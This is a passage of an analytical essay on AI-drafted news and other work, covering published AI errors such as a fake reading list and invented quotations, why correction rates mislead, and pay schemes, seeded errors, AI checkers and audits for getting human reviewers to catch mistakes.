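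The most extreme output is at Quartz, a business site. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one writer's name on 8 October 2026 and estimated the writer's daily output at around 20,000 words. Most of the site's AI-assisted content is rewritten from other sources. Publishing 52 articles in an eight-hour day leaves about nine minutes for each. Reading 20,000 words once, at 250 words a minute, takes 80 minutes, not including time to compare them with the sources. The count is evidence that there was little time for checking, but it doesn't explain why, and the writer may have no target.

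Executives sometimes measure the benefit of AI tools in money. The chief executive of the Independent, a British news site, says that editors who use its AI tools are six times more economically productive (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Independent says editors using AI newsroom tools are six times more productive*). That figure doesn't show whether errors per article rose or fell.

A newsroom can also loosen its checking rules while it is trying to speed up. Nieman Lab (2024) found that Newsweek's AI policy originally required at least three journalists to help produce a story when AI did core work such as writing or research. The magazine removed that requirement some time after 2 March 2024, though it still required journalists to take part in each step.

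### What a correction rate misses

An editor may judge whether quality has suffered by the number of corrections per 100 articles. A hypothetical news site publishes 1,000 articles a month, then adopts AI drafts and publishes 3,000. It corrects every error that readers report.

| | Before AI drafts | With AI drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Articles a month | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Escape rate | 5% | 8% |
| Articles with an escaped error | 50 | 240 |
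| Share of those errors that readers report | 40% | 15% |
| Corrections | 20 | 36 |
| Corrections per 100 articles | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Faulty articles never corrected | 30 | 204 |

The correction rate falls by 40 percent, even though a larger share of articles contain errors and nearly seven times as many faulty articles stay uncorrected. Readers report a smaller share of errors because the same audience is spread over three times as many articles. Articles rewritten from other websites may also have fewer readers who can recognise a mistake, because nobody was interviewed for them who would notice a misquotation.

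Publishers can lower the rate further by changing an article without saying so. *Erroneous AI* (2026), published in the press magazine CJR, describes such a case at the Sacramento Bee, a McClatchy paper. In April 2026 the paper used the content scaling agent to produce an article about sexual assault allegations against a member of Congress. One sentence mixed up the experiences of different women. The reporters whose work the tool had drawn on reviewed the article before publication, as company policy required, but missed the mistake. The paper later removed the sentence without publishing a correction.

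McClatchy disputes part of this account. Greg Farmer, its executive vice president of local news, said that the journalists had confirmed the article was factual, and that an editor changed it because it was unclear which of four anonymous witnesses had made a statement. The sentence doesn't appear in any count of corrections, whether it was wrong or only ambiguous.

A newsroom that invites complaints and investigates all of them will publish more corrections than one that ignores its readers, even if its own articles are more accurate. An editor who rewards staff for a low correction rate gives them a reason to discourage complaints.

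### The summer reading list

The reading list appeared in "Heat Index," a summer supplement that King Features, a syndicator owned by Hearst, produced and licensed to newspapers. Marco Buscaglia, a freelancer, wrote the list with help from AI. He admitted that more than half of the books were fake and that he had not double-checked the AI's output, according to the Tribune Chronicle's *Fictional fiction* (2025). FOX 32 Chicago's *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list* notes that the first entry was *Tidewater Dreams*, a nonexistent novel attributed to Isabel Allende.

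King Features, which had the next chance to catch the problem, told the owner of the Chicago Sun-Times that it had a strict policy against creating content with AI. Such a ban doesn't help editors detect false titles, and it may even discourage them from checking if they assume that writers obey it.

The Chicago Sun-Times had the last chance to catch the errors before print, but its owner, Chicago Public Media, told 404 Media that nobody there had reviewed the section or earlier inserts from King Features (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). The main reason, according to a remark quoted by Willison, was that the material came from a newspaper publisher. The section ran on Sunday 18 May 2025, and the Philadelphia Inquirer carried it too.

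Readers found the errors within two days, though nobody paid to work on the list had caught them. One reader posted a photograph of the list online. WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers* reports that the list had no byline, but Buscaglia claimed responsibility and said that the Sun-Times trusted the content it bought to be accurate. King Features fired him. Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* reports that the head of Chicago Public Media called the errors unacceptable and said that subscribers would not be charged for that edition.

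Looking up a title in a library catalogue takes about a minute, so checking the list would have been far less trouble than the scandal was. If Buscaglia earned a fixed fee, checking would not have raised his pay, and an unsigned list in a supplement nobody reviewed must have seemed low-risk. The risk turned out to be much greater. However, he did not blame pay or deadlines. According to 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List*, he was embarrassed to have missed such an obvious mistake.

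The arrangement, in which the buyer paid for finished pages and relied on the seller to check them, is a more likely cause of this failure than staff cuts. Two months before the list appeared, the Sun-Times had announced that 20 percent of its staff had accepted buyouts, according to Connecticut Public (2025). The buyouts probably didn't cause the failure, because the paper had not reviewed these inserts when it had more people.

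### Quotations that nobody said

In 2026 the New York Times quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, as saying something he had never said. According to the newspaper's note, which CJR reproduces in its article on the Sacramento Bee, an AI tool had summarised Poilievre's views and presented the summary as a quotation. The reporter used it in an article about Mark Carney, the prime minister, without checking it against anything Poilievre had said. The Times said in the note that the reporter should have verified the tool's output.

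The reporter was the paper's Canada bureau chief, a senior staff position, so a fee per article is unlikely to have caused the error, although a deadline may have contributed. The paper later reminded its freelancers that they must not submit AI-generated material. A spokesperson said the reminder was unrelated to the Poilievre quotation.

Steven Rosenbaum had no daily quota when he wrote a book about truth in the age of AI. In *I wrote The Future of Truth*, Rosenbaum (2026) admits that 26 of the book's quotations did not hold up when checked, even though the manuscript had gone through five rounds of editing with more than 4,000 tracked changes. Repeated editing does not replace checking quotations, because an editor has to open the source to discover that a quotation is false.

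Quotations are also what AI gets wrong most often at Cleveland.com, according to CJR's *In This Cleveland Newsroom, AI Is Writing (But Not Reporting) the News* (2026). In January 2026 the site set up a desk where an "AI rewrite specialist" uses a chatbot to turn reporters' notes into articles. The specialist and the reporter both check the result. Leila Atassi, the editor in charge, said in February that some errors had come up but none had been published. Her account covers only the errors that someone had found in the desk's first six weeks or so.

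Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Journalist Accuses Ohio's Main Newspaper*, reports that in September a journalist accused the site of running an article from its AI "Express Desk" under her name without her knowledge while she was on her honeymoon. If she is right, the site published the article without the reporter's half of the check.

These cases are too selective to show how common such errors are, or how many are caused by volume incentives. They became news because the mistakes were embarrassing and easy to prove. A party leader can deny a quotation and anyone can check whether a novel exists, but few readers can tell that a figure from a town's budget is wrong. The cases also leave out newsrooms whose reporters check carefully despite a heavy quota.

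### Checking articles without waiting for complaints

For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), Russell, Karpinska and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the articles themselves. They collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025 and ran them through Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Pangram labelled 5.2 percent of the articles as AI-generated and about 4 percent as a mixture of human and AI writing.

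The researchers then fact-checked 100 articles labelled as AI-generated and 100 labelled as human-written. They found at least one invented or false claim in 41 percent of the first group and 5 percent of the second. One newspaper's article about its own history said it printed five days a week instead of two. In another newspaper's report of a county meeting, most of the quotations did not match the transcript.

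With 100 articles in each group, the true rates could be about 32 to 51 percent in one group and 2 to 11 percent in the other. Chance therefore can't explain the difference, but differences between newsrooms might explain part of it. Pangram flagged 9.3 percent of articles at papers with a circulation below 100,000, compared with 1.7 percent at larger ones. Small papers also tend to have fewer editors, so they might miss more errors even in articles written by people. The comparison also mixes topics and does not separate newsrooms with story targets from those without.

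The labels are less of a worry. Pangram's developers are among the researchers, but a rival detector agreed with Pangram's labels on 88 percent of a sample of 1,000 articles. Most disagreements were over articles that Pangram labelled as AI-generated. If people wrote some of those, removing them would probably make the difference in errors larger.

At these rates, about two of every 100 newspaper articles were AI-generated and contained a false claim, while four or five were human-written and contained one. People were still the larger source of errors because they wrote far more of the articles. If the share of AI-generated articles doubled and the error rates stayed the same, the two groups would contribute about equally.

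Both the share and the rates have probably changed since 2025, because AI systems now make fewer mistakes and more people use them. Chavda (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, presents a Pew Research Center study that found significant signs of AI writing on 10 percent of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026, and that share was still rising. The sample covers the whole web, so it gives only a rough idea of the trend at newspapers.

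Few readers know which articles to be careful with. Russell and colleagues examined 200 flagged articles from different newspapers, and only seven disclosed the use of AI. Who owns a newspaper is not a reliable guide either. Pangram flagged under 1 percent of articles in Hearst's newspapers, but a Hearst subsidiary sold the summer reading list to other publishers.

### More reporting or more rewriting

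Publishers reply that AI frees reporters for more important work than typing. In the clearest example, Atassi told CJR that Cleveland.com reporters produce as many stories a week as before but have gained an extra day for reporting. One of them used the time to sit at kitchen tables with farming families whose county faced a large industrial land deal.

That gain depended on a decision not to ask for more stories. Chris Quinn, the site's editor, says the aim is not to increase production. Earlier AI tools at the newsroom, including programs that searched for leads, turned up more stories than expected. A manager with a traffic target might have welcomed that, but reporters ended up spending more time typing than ever.

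At Newsquest, reporters who use AI cover shop openings, fundraisers and charity events, while their colleagues build up sources and pursue exclusive stories, according to AOP, a trade body for online publishers. This resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. Reporters who do investigations no longer have to fill the paper as well. But the reporters who use AI, whose output is easiest to count, still have to check its drafts, and that work is hard to measure.

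Publishers also argue that some local coverage would not exist without AI. Abu-Fadel describes a Reach tool that found a story on page 33 of a 35-page planning document, about a mill due for demolition. A small newsroom might never have read that far. Residents may be better off with an article that has a small chance of error than with no article, especially if a reporter makes a call or two before publishing it.

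The argument is weaker when the AI rewrites an existing story. A reporter at McClatchy's Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania had written that a military museum would stay closed for renovations until the following year. The content scaling agent later produced a version for people searching for something to do on Memorial Day, telling them that the museum was still closed. What's New in Publishing points out that this version added little new information. Such an article provides no new coverage to offset any errors, and a reporter has to spend time checking it.

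Earlier in 2026, McClatchy defended itself by pointing out that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year before, but in September it announced deep layoffs. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that Farmer told staff the company was investing in journalism strengthened by "sources, investigation, verification, context and judgement". The company laid off 10 of the Idaho Statesman's 18 reporters and three of its four editors. One editor now has to do checking that four could once share, while the AI tool can produce as many versions of a story as before.

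## Audits, seeded errors and other ways to pay for checking

The one editor left at the Idaho Statesman needs time to check stories more than a bonus for checking them. Many other people who correct AI drafts could find time to check them but would lose money by doing so. Paying them for correct items instead of finished ones can work while AI drafts are often wrong, but it becomes very expensive as the drafts improve.

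### Paying for correct items

Suppose a worker can catch any share *e* of the errors in AI drafts, and doing so takes effort worth *e*²/2 to the worker. Catching half of the errors then costs the worker 0.125 per item, in whatever unit of money the client uses. The client pays a reward *R* for each correct item and nothing for a wrong one. If a share *p* of drafts contain an error, checking raises the chance of earning the reward by *pe*. The worker picks the *e* that maximises

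*Rpe* − *e*²/2,

which gives *e* = *Rp*.

The client must pay 5 per correct item to have half of the errors caught when 10 percent of drafts are wrong, and 50 when 1 percent are. The reward has to grow because, at the lower error rate, a worker who checks nothing earns it on 99 items out of 100. The client's average bill rises from 4.75 to almost 50 per item, while the number of errors caught falls by 90 percent. Each error caught therefore costs the client 9,950 instead of 95.

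Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the *human-AI contracting paradox*. According to an article by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a rational firm may respond by delaying the adoption of better AI, relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. Choosing the less reliable system makes sense only if people catch nearly all of its errors. In the example, the better system with no checking lets through 1 error per 100 items, while the less reliable one lets through 5 when people catch half of its errors.

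Wu and Sundararajan (2025), in *Incentives for Digital Twins*, use a simpler model in which the worker either makes an effort or doesn't. The bonus for a good result must equal the cost of the effort divided by how much the effort raises the chance of success. The better the AI does alone, the less the worker's effort adds to that chance. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, describe the same effect in finance, where better AI makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks.

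In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove two lower bounds on the expected pay needed to sustain a given effort from workers who don't mind risk. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct items, it must be at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the draft error rate and *C* depends on the effort. Under any rule where more correct items never reduce pay, the minimum grows with log(1/*p*), so it doubles when the error rate falls from 10 to 1 percent and doubles again by 0.01 percent. Random spot checks don't remove this minimum, because a correct draft passes them without any help from the worker. Paying workers for agreeing with each other doesn't help either, since workers who all accept the same draft agree perfectly.

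The proof of the more general theorem requires a single pay rule to sustain the effort at every draft error rate, so it does not cover a client who knows the rate and designs a rule around it, such as a bonus for a batch with no errors. With 1 percent of drafts wrong, a bonus of about 82 for 100 correct items would lead the same worker to catch half of the errors, and would cost the client only about 0.50 per item. But the client must know that all 100 items are correct, and finding out takes more checking than the worker does. If the client audits one item in ten, the batch must contain 1,000 items to give the same incentive at the same cost per item.

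Both theorems also assume that pay can't fall below zero. Without that limit, the client could pay a flat 0.375 per item and charge the worker 50 for each escaped error. The worker would again catch half of the errors and break even on average. But one escaped error would cost the worker the pay for 133 items, and few workers could afford that or agree to it.

AI can raise what a firm must pay for careful work even when it doesn't change how often careless work succeeds. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026), in *Toward a Bad Job Economy*, assume that AI reduces the effort of acceptable work more than the effort of careful work. Suppose careful work takes effort that a worker values at 4 and always produces something worth 50 to the firm, while low-effort work takes effort valued at 2 and succeeds 80 percent of the time. The firm must pay 10 for each success to make careful work worthwhile for the worker,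 which leaves a profit of 40. If AI cuts the two effort values to 3 and 0.5, the payment has to rise to 12.5 and profit from careful work falls to 37.5. The firm can earn more, 39.5, by paying a worker with no other options 0.5 for low-effort work. Both the firm and the worker are then worse off than before AI.

### Paying for seeded errors

Yin and colleagues propose that the client put a seeded error in a random share ρ of items and pay the worker a bonus *b* for each one corrected. Since the worker can't tell which items have been altered, a worker who catches a share *e* of errors earns ρ*be* per item on average, and the best choice is *e* = ρ*b*. With 5 percent of items seeded and a bonus of 10, the worker catches half of the errors, whatever the error rate in the drafts. The expected bonus is 0.25 per item, compared with almost 50 when the client pays for correct items and 1 percent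 of drafts are wrong.

Seeding errors in 1 percent of items and paying a bonus of 50 for each one caught gives the same incentive for the same expected bonus, but the worker's income varies more. Under either scheme, the bonus can influence how workers check only if they know about it.

Seeding errors solves the problem of how to pay for effort, but the checking may still cost more than it saves. At 0.25 per item, each real error caught costs the client about 50 when 1 percent of drafts are wrong and 500 when 0.1 percent are, plus the cost of preparing the seeds. If a missed error does less damage than that, the client is better off without the checking.

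The model also fixes the number of items, so it leaves out the pressure of volume pay. That pressure matters in the earlier piece-rate illustration, where an item pays $10 and another is always waiting. If the worker has no other exposure and 5 percent of items contain a seed, a bonus below $100 for each seed caught has no effect. A $200 bonus leads to about 3 minutes of checking. The bonus partly works as another piece rate, because a worker who handles more items also encounters more seeds.

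Suppose the client limits the worker to 24 items in an eight-hour day, so hurrying earns nothing, and the worker would give up 5 cents to avoid a minute of checking. A bonus of about $37 for each seed caught is then enough to get the worker to check each item for 10 minutes. Seeding therefore works far better with a volume cap than as a way to offset a piece rate. An employer who can't cap volume could pay for the share of seeds caught instead of the number, which at least removes the reward for encountering more seeds.

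Yin and colleagues tested the bonus only on simulated workers, who labelled survey and protein data and responded to it as the model predicts. The scheme cut the budget needed for a given precision by about 80 percent for the survey data and 70 percent for the protein data. It still beat the alternatives when the simulated workers responded only a quarter to three-quarters as strongly as the employer expected, but real workers may respond differently.

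Airports have more experience with planted errors, though mostly without bonuses. Many project images of guns and explosives onto X-rays of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* explains that screeners who spot a fake threat immediately learn that it was fake, and those whose monthly scores fall below a standard must take remedial training. The fakes also counter the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss rare targets. Rewards reduced this effect in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*. If 1 percent of AI drafts are wrong, seeding errors in another 5 percent makes errors about six times as common for the checker.

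### When seeds mislead

Workers who recognise the seeds can collect the bonus and ignore everything else. Yin and colleagues show that the incentive to check ordinary-looking items falls in proportion to the perceived chance that they contain a seed. If that chance seems to be 4 percent instead of 5 percent, the worker in the example catches 40 percent of errors instead of 50. The incentive disappears only if the worker can identify every seed before checking.

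Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the AI system made and someone later corrected. Nothing marks these mistakes as planted, but they include only those that somebody caught, and they may come from an older system that failed in different ways. Altering correct drafts is easier to do in bulk, but a clumsy alteration may stand out. That matters less in tasks like proofreading, where finding an error takes most of the work and correcting it is quick, because the worker still has to read the text to collect the bonus.

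A high score on seeded errors doesn't guarantee that a worker catches real ones. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review code for computer chips. On the same 42 designs, the models missed 28 of 504 real errors but only 9 of 504 seeded ones. Mahmud suggests that a seeded error often changes one visible symbol, while a real one is in plausible-looking code written by an AI system. Human reviewers may differ, but an employer who relied only on seeded errors in this case would have underestimated the rate of missed real errors by about two-thirds.

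*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in research papers. AI systems found the first set of planted errors so easily that the test was useless. Making better ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes, so that a careful reader would notice something missing. Errors planted in medical notes should also include missing allergies, not only wrong drugs.

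*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a test set with an unaltered copy of each paper and three copies with a few errors each, ranging from subtle to blatant. The unaltered copies show how often reviewers object to something correct. A workplace test needs unaltered copies too, because a bonus for corrections can lead people to change things that were right, and post-editors already introduce new errors without one.

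The client must replace every seeded item with the correct version before delivery, or customers may receive errors that the client created. Suppose 5 percent of items are seeded, 1 percent of drafts contain a real error, and workers miss half of each kind. Then 2.5 of every 100 items leave the worker with a planted error and 0.5 with a real one. If the replacement fails once in 50 times, seeding increases the number of errors that customers receive by about a tenth. For medical notes and working software, it is safer to seed copies of old items that nobody will use.

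### What the alternatives cost

| Remedy | Main cost | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay by time | The client pays for slow work | A minimum pace brings the pressure back, or workers lose nothing by missing errors |
| Unpaid rework | Workers pay for errors they may not have been able to find | Few errors are traced, or rework is quick |
| Volume cap | Less finished work | Workers spend the spare time on something else |
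| Random audit | Auditors' time | Errors are too rare to show up in a sample |
| Second reader | Another check of every item | Each reader relies on the other |
| Sources and tests | Setting them up | Nobody thought to test for the error |
| AI checker | People's time on false alarms | It misses the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft |

Paying by time and capping volume both remove the gain from hurrying. A cap does so even under a piece rate, because a worker who has finished the day's items can't earn more. *Flow-by-Flow* argues for caps where outsiders can submit as much as they like. If reviewing work grows by 30 percent a year, twice as many reviewers would fall behind again in only 2.6 years, whereas a cap can stop the growth. In 2026 the preprint site arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month.

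A cap on the number of items gives people a reason to make each one longer, so *Flow-by-Flow* proposes weighting submissions by features that are easy to count, such as pages and references. The drawback is that some good work has to wait. A cap also gives people time to check but no reason to, so it combines well with a bonus for finding seeded errors.

Unpaid rework, which Safelite used, is a weak penalty when redoing an item takes a few minutes. A client could make it heavier by asking the worker to recheck the last 20 items whenever an audit finds an error. At 6 minutes each, that takes two hours, or $60 of the worker's time at $30 an hour. But if audits cover only one item in 20, the worker's exposure, or expected penalty, is $3 per escaped error. In the piece-rate illustration, the worker doesn't start checking until exposure reaches about $17. The client would have to charge $800 for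 each error found to create $40 of exposure with the same audits.

Random audits are also a poor way to tell individual workers apart. Suppose 20 percent of drafts contain an error, a careful worker lets through errors in 1 percent of items, and a careless one in 5 percent. An employer who audits 40 items from each will find at least one error in the careful worker's sample a third of the time, and none in the careless worker's 13 percent of the time. Seeded errors distinguish the two much better. If the employer plants 40 errors that are as hard to catch as the real ones, the careful worker would miss two on average and the careless one ten. Allowing up to five misses would wrongly fail the careful worker about 1 percent of the time and wrongly pass the careless one about 4 percent of the time. The employer still needs some ordinary audits to check that the seeded errors resemble real ones.

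The contracting paradox is harder to solve for a second reader. If 10 percent of drafts are wrong and the first reader catches half of the errors, the second reader sees errors in only 5 percent of items. The client then has to offer a reward of 10 per correct item, instead of 5, to get the second reader to catch half of the remaining errors. The first reader may also check less carefully, knowing that someone else will look. The client can limit both problems by planting different errors for each reader, so that neither can rely on the other to catch them.

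Making errors quicker to find is the most attractive remedy, because it helps even if nobody changes the pay. Links to sources, automated tests and highlights on suspicious words can all do this. In the piece-rate illustration, a worker with $40 of exposure checks each draft for 6.1 minutes and lets through errors in 6 percent of items. If finding an error takes half as long, the worker checks for 4.2 minutes and lets through errors in 3.7 percent. The worker earns more per hour and the client receives fewer errors. The exposure needed to make any checking worthwhile also falls, from $17 to $10.

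Rule-based checks can beat a reader's judgement where the rule is clear. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), AI judges and a rule-based checker used the same evidence to look for planted faults in research claims, and the AI judges did worse. One judge accepted a figure of 84.75 where the evidence gave 84.77. But a rule-based checker finds only violations of rules that someone wrote down, so it can confirm that a quotation matches a transcript but not that the quotation is fair to the speaker.

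### AI checkers and false alarms

In Mahmud's tests, false alarms were a bigger problem than missed errors. Across the 12 models, the AI reviewers rejected 24 percent of correct designs and missed 4 percent of faulty ones. Claude Haiku 5.5, which tied for the highest accuracy, rejected 1.8 percent of correct designs and missed 3.5 percent of faulty ones. If it had the same error rates on 1,000 drafts, 10 of which were wrong, it would flag about 28, including 18 that were fine.

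That is still very useful, because a person would have only 28 drafts to check instead of 1,000, and about 35 percent of those would contain an error. Paying for correct items then becomes affordable again, because the reward needed for a worker to catch half of the errors falls from 50 to about 1.40. The false alarms don't have to take much time either. *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* reports that reviewing with an AI system's help was faster than proofreading by people alone, even though only 56.5 percent of the system's alerts on 800 consecutive reports were right.

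Errors that the AI checker misses reach the client, so it matters whether the checker shares the drafting system's weaknesses. Asking the same model repeatedly barely helps. When Mahmud took five answers from each of three models, all five were identical for more than 90 percent of designs, and taking the majority answer didn't improve accuracy.

A different model may catch more errors than the one that wrote the work. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) found that two reviews by the model that wrote the work caught 42.7 percent of planted errors, while replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised that to 56.7 percent. But the mixed pair did not clearly beat two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than two different ones. Evidence on how much different models' mistakes overlap is mixed. *How Well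 Does AI Peer Review Work?* describes the errors that different systems can catch as surprisingly uncorrelated, but Song cites an analysis, largely of multiple-choice tests, in which two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time.

*Flow-by-Flow* objects that someone must verify an AI checker's work too, especially where a person is legally responsible for the result. That is a good reason to audit the drafts the checker passes as well as those it flags, but it doesn't justify having people read every draft, because the work of hurried readers also needs verifying.

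An employer can go further and let the AI system settle the cases where it is confident. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested this with people who judged whether statements were true. When the AI system was confident, people who saw its assessment did worse than the system alone. The best arrangement automated those cases and gave people the uncertain ones. Holstein and colleagues' bonuses for independent work on images where the AI was unsure follow a similar logic. The arrangement also fits the Wharton article's advice to use AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.

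The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, the best mixture of people and AI would be only negligibly more accurate than AI alone. On a task like that, an employer gains little from improving how it pays checkers. The employer would need to measure whether the same is true of other tasks.

### Measuring time saved and errors added

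Before changing pay, an employer should find out whether AI drafts still help after accounting for their errors. It can randomly assign similar items to be done with or without AI, record how long each takes, and have auditors look for errors in the finished work without knowing which items started as AI drafts. The auditors must examine both groups, because people working without AI make errors too.

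Lijo combines the results into a *break-even error cost*, which is the time saved per item divided by the extra escaped errors per item. If AI saves 18 minutes per item and adds 3 escaped errors per 100 items, the break-even error cost is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes. AI then saves time overall only if an escaped error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with later. Managers who disagree about how bad an error is can each compare this figure with their own estimate.

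The break-even figure can be uncomfortably low. Lijo applies the formula to an experiment in which management consultants worked on a problem chosen because AI handled it badly. Consultants who had GPT-4 and some training in using it finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without it, but only 60 percent of their answers were correct, compared with 84.5 percent for those without it. On that problem, AI was worth using only if a wrong answer did less harm than losing about 47 minutes of work.

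Comparing error rates takes a larger sample than comparing time spent, because few items contain errors. Suppose auditors examine 200 items from each group and find errors in 8 percent of the AI-assisted items and 5 percent of the others. The true error rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from 2 percentage points lower to 8 points higher than without it. The break-even cost of an error could then be as low as 230 minutes, or AI might add no errors at all. With 1,000 items in each group, the plausible increase narrows to between about 1 and 5 points, and the break-even cost to between roughly 350 and 2,100 minutes.

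Weak audits make AI look better than it is. If auditors miss half of the errors in both groups, the 3 extra errors per 100 items appear as 1.5, and the break-even point appears to be 1,200 minutes. Planting errors in the finished work before the audit gives a rough estimate of how many the auditors miss.

The same method can test a pay rule. The employer gives everyone AI drafts, randomly assigns some workers to a piece rate and others to an hourly wage, and audits the results. If the piece rate saves 6 minutes per item but adds 4 errors per 100 items, it is worth keeping only if preventing an error is worth less than 150 minutes of work. The employer can then try the remedies in order of cost. Source links and tests come first because they can reduce errors without slowing anyone down. If people still check too little, the employer can cap volume to give them time to check and seed errors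 to give them a reason to.

### When to stop checking

Some AI drafts are good enough to use unchecked, but an employer needs many audits to know that. If 1 percent of drafts were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* drafts would be 0.99ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent after 299 drafts. An employer who audits 299 drafts thoroughly and finds no errors can therefore be 95 percent confident that the draft error rate is below 1 percent. The number of clean audits needed is about 3 divided by the tolerated error rate. A tolerated rate of 5 percent requires 59 clean audits, and 0.1 percent requires 2,995.

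The auditors must examine the drafts before anyone corrects them. Error-free finished items may only show that the workers are good at finding errors, which is a reason to keep the workers.

The test is so strict that a system with half the tolerated error rate has only a 22 percent chance of producing the required run of clean drafts. A system can still pass with one error, but for a 1 percent limit the employer must then check about 470 drafts in total instead of 299. Employers should decide the sample size in advance, because someone who keeps auditing until the results look good will eventually approve a system that isn't good enough.

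Lijo's own experiment shows when it makes sense to drop the check. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrote 140 financial briefs without an error. A stronger model reviewed 20 of them and made no corrections. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having the stronger model write the briefs by itself, and took 3.2 times as long. At the costs Lijo had set, checking was worthwhile only if more than 4.5 percent of drafts were wrong, and about 67 clean audits would have been enough to rule out an error rate that high.

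Such a result applies only to the kind of work in the sample. An employer should repeat the audits after changing the AI system or using it for a new type of document. In the meantime, the employer should keep auditing a few drafts, because nobody is correcting them any more and only an audit would reveal a change in the error rate.

### When auditors can't judge the work

These checks work only if the auditor can recognise an error. For a long-term strategy or a research plan, experts may disagree about what a good answer looks like, and the results may take years to appear. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that people may approve such work even when it is wrong. Reviewers are especially unlikely to notice errors that come from a misunderstanding they share with the AI system. A long run of clean audits therefore does not show that the work is correct.

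An employer can test the auditors on old plans whose outcomes the employer knows and the auditors don't. If the auditors can't tell the plans that failed from those that succeeded, their verdicts shouldn't be used to set anyone's pay or to decide whether checking can stop. The employer can also have someone redo part of the work without seeing the AI draft. If the two versions have different conclusions, at least one is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, particularly if the second worker secretly used the same AI system.

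Most documents of this kind contain some parts that people can check. Someone can confirm that the cited papers exist and that the figures match their sources, even if nobody can say whether the recommendation is wise. Seeded errors and bonuses are worth using for these checks, but a good score on them is little evidence that the recommendation is sound, and an employer who pays only for them will draw effort away from it. For the judgement itself, Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice still applies, and the employer should pay for time rather than for the number of documents. Where a bad recommendation could do lasting harm, it is safer to act on it in small steps, so that people can notice errors before they do much damage.
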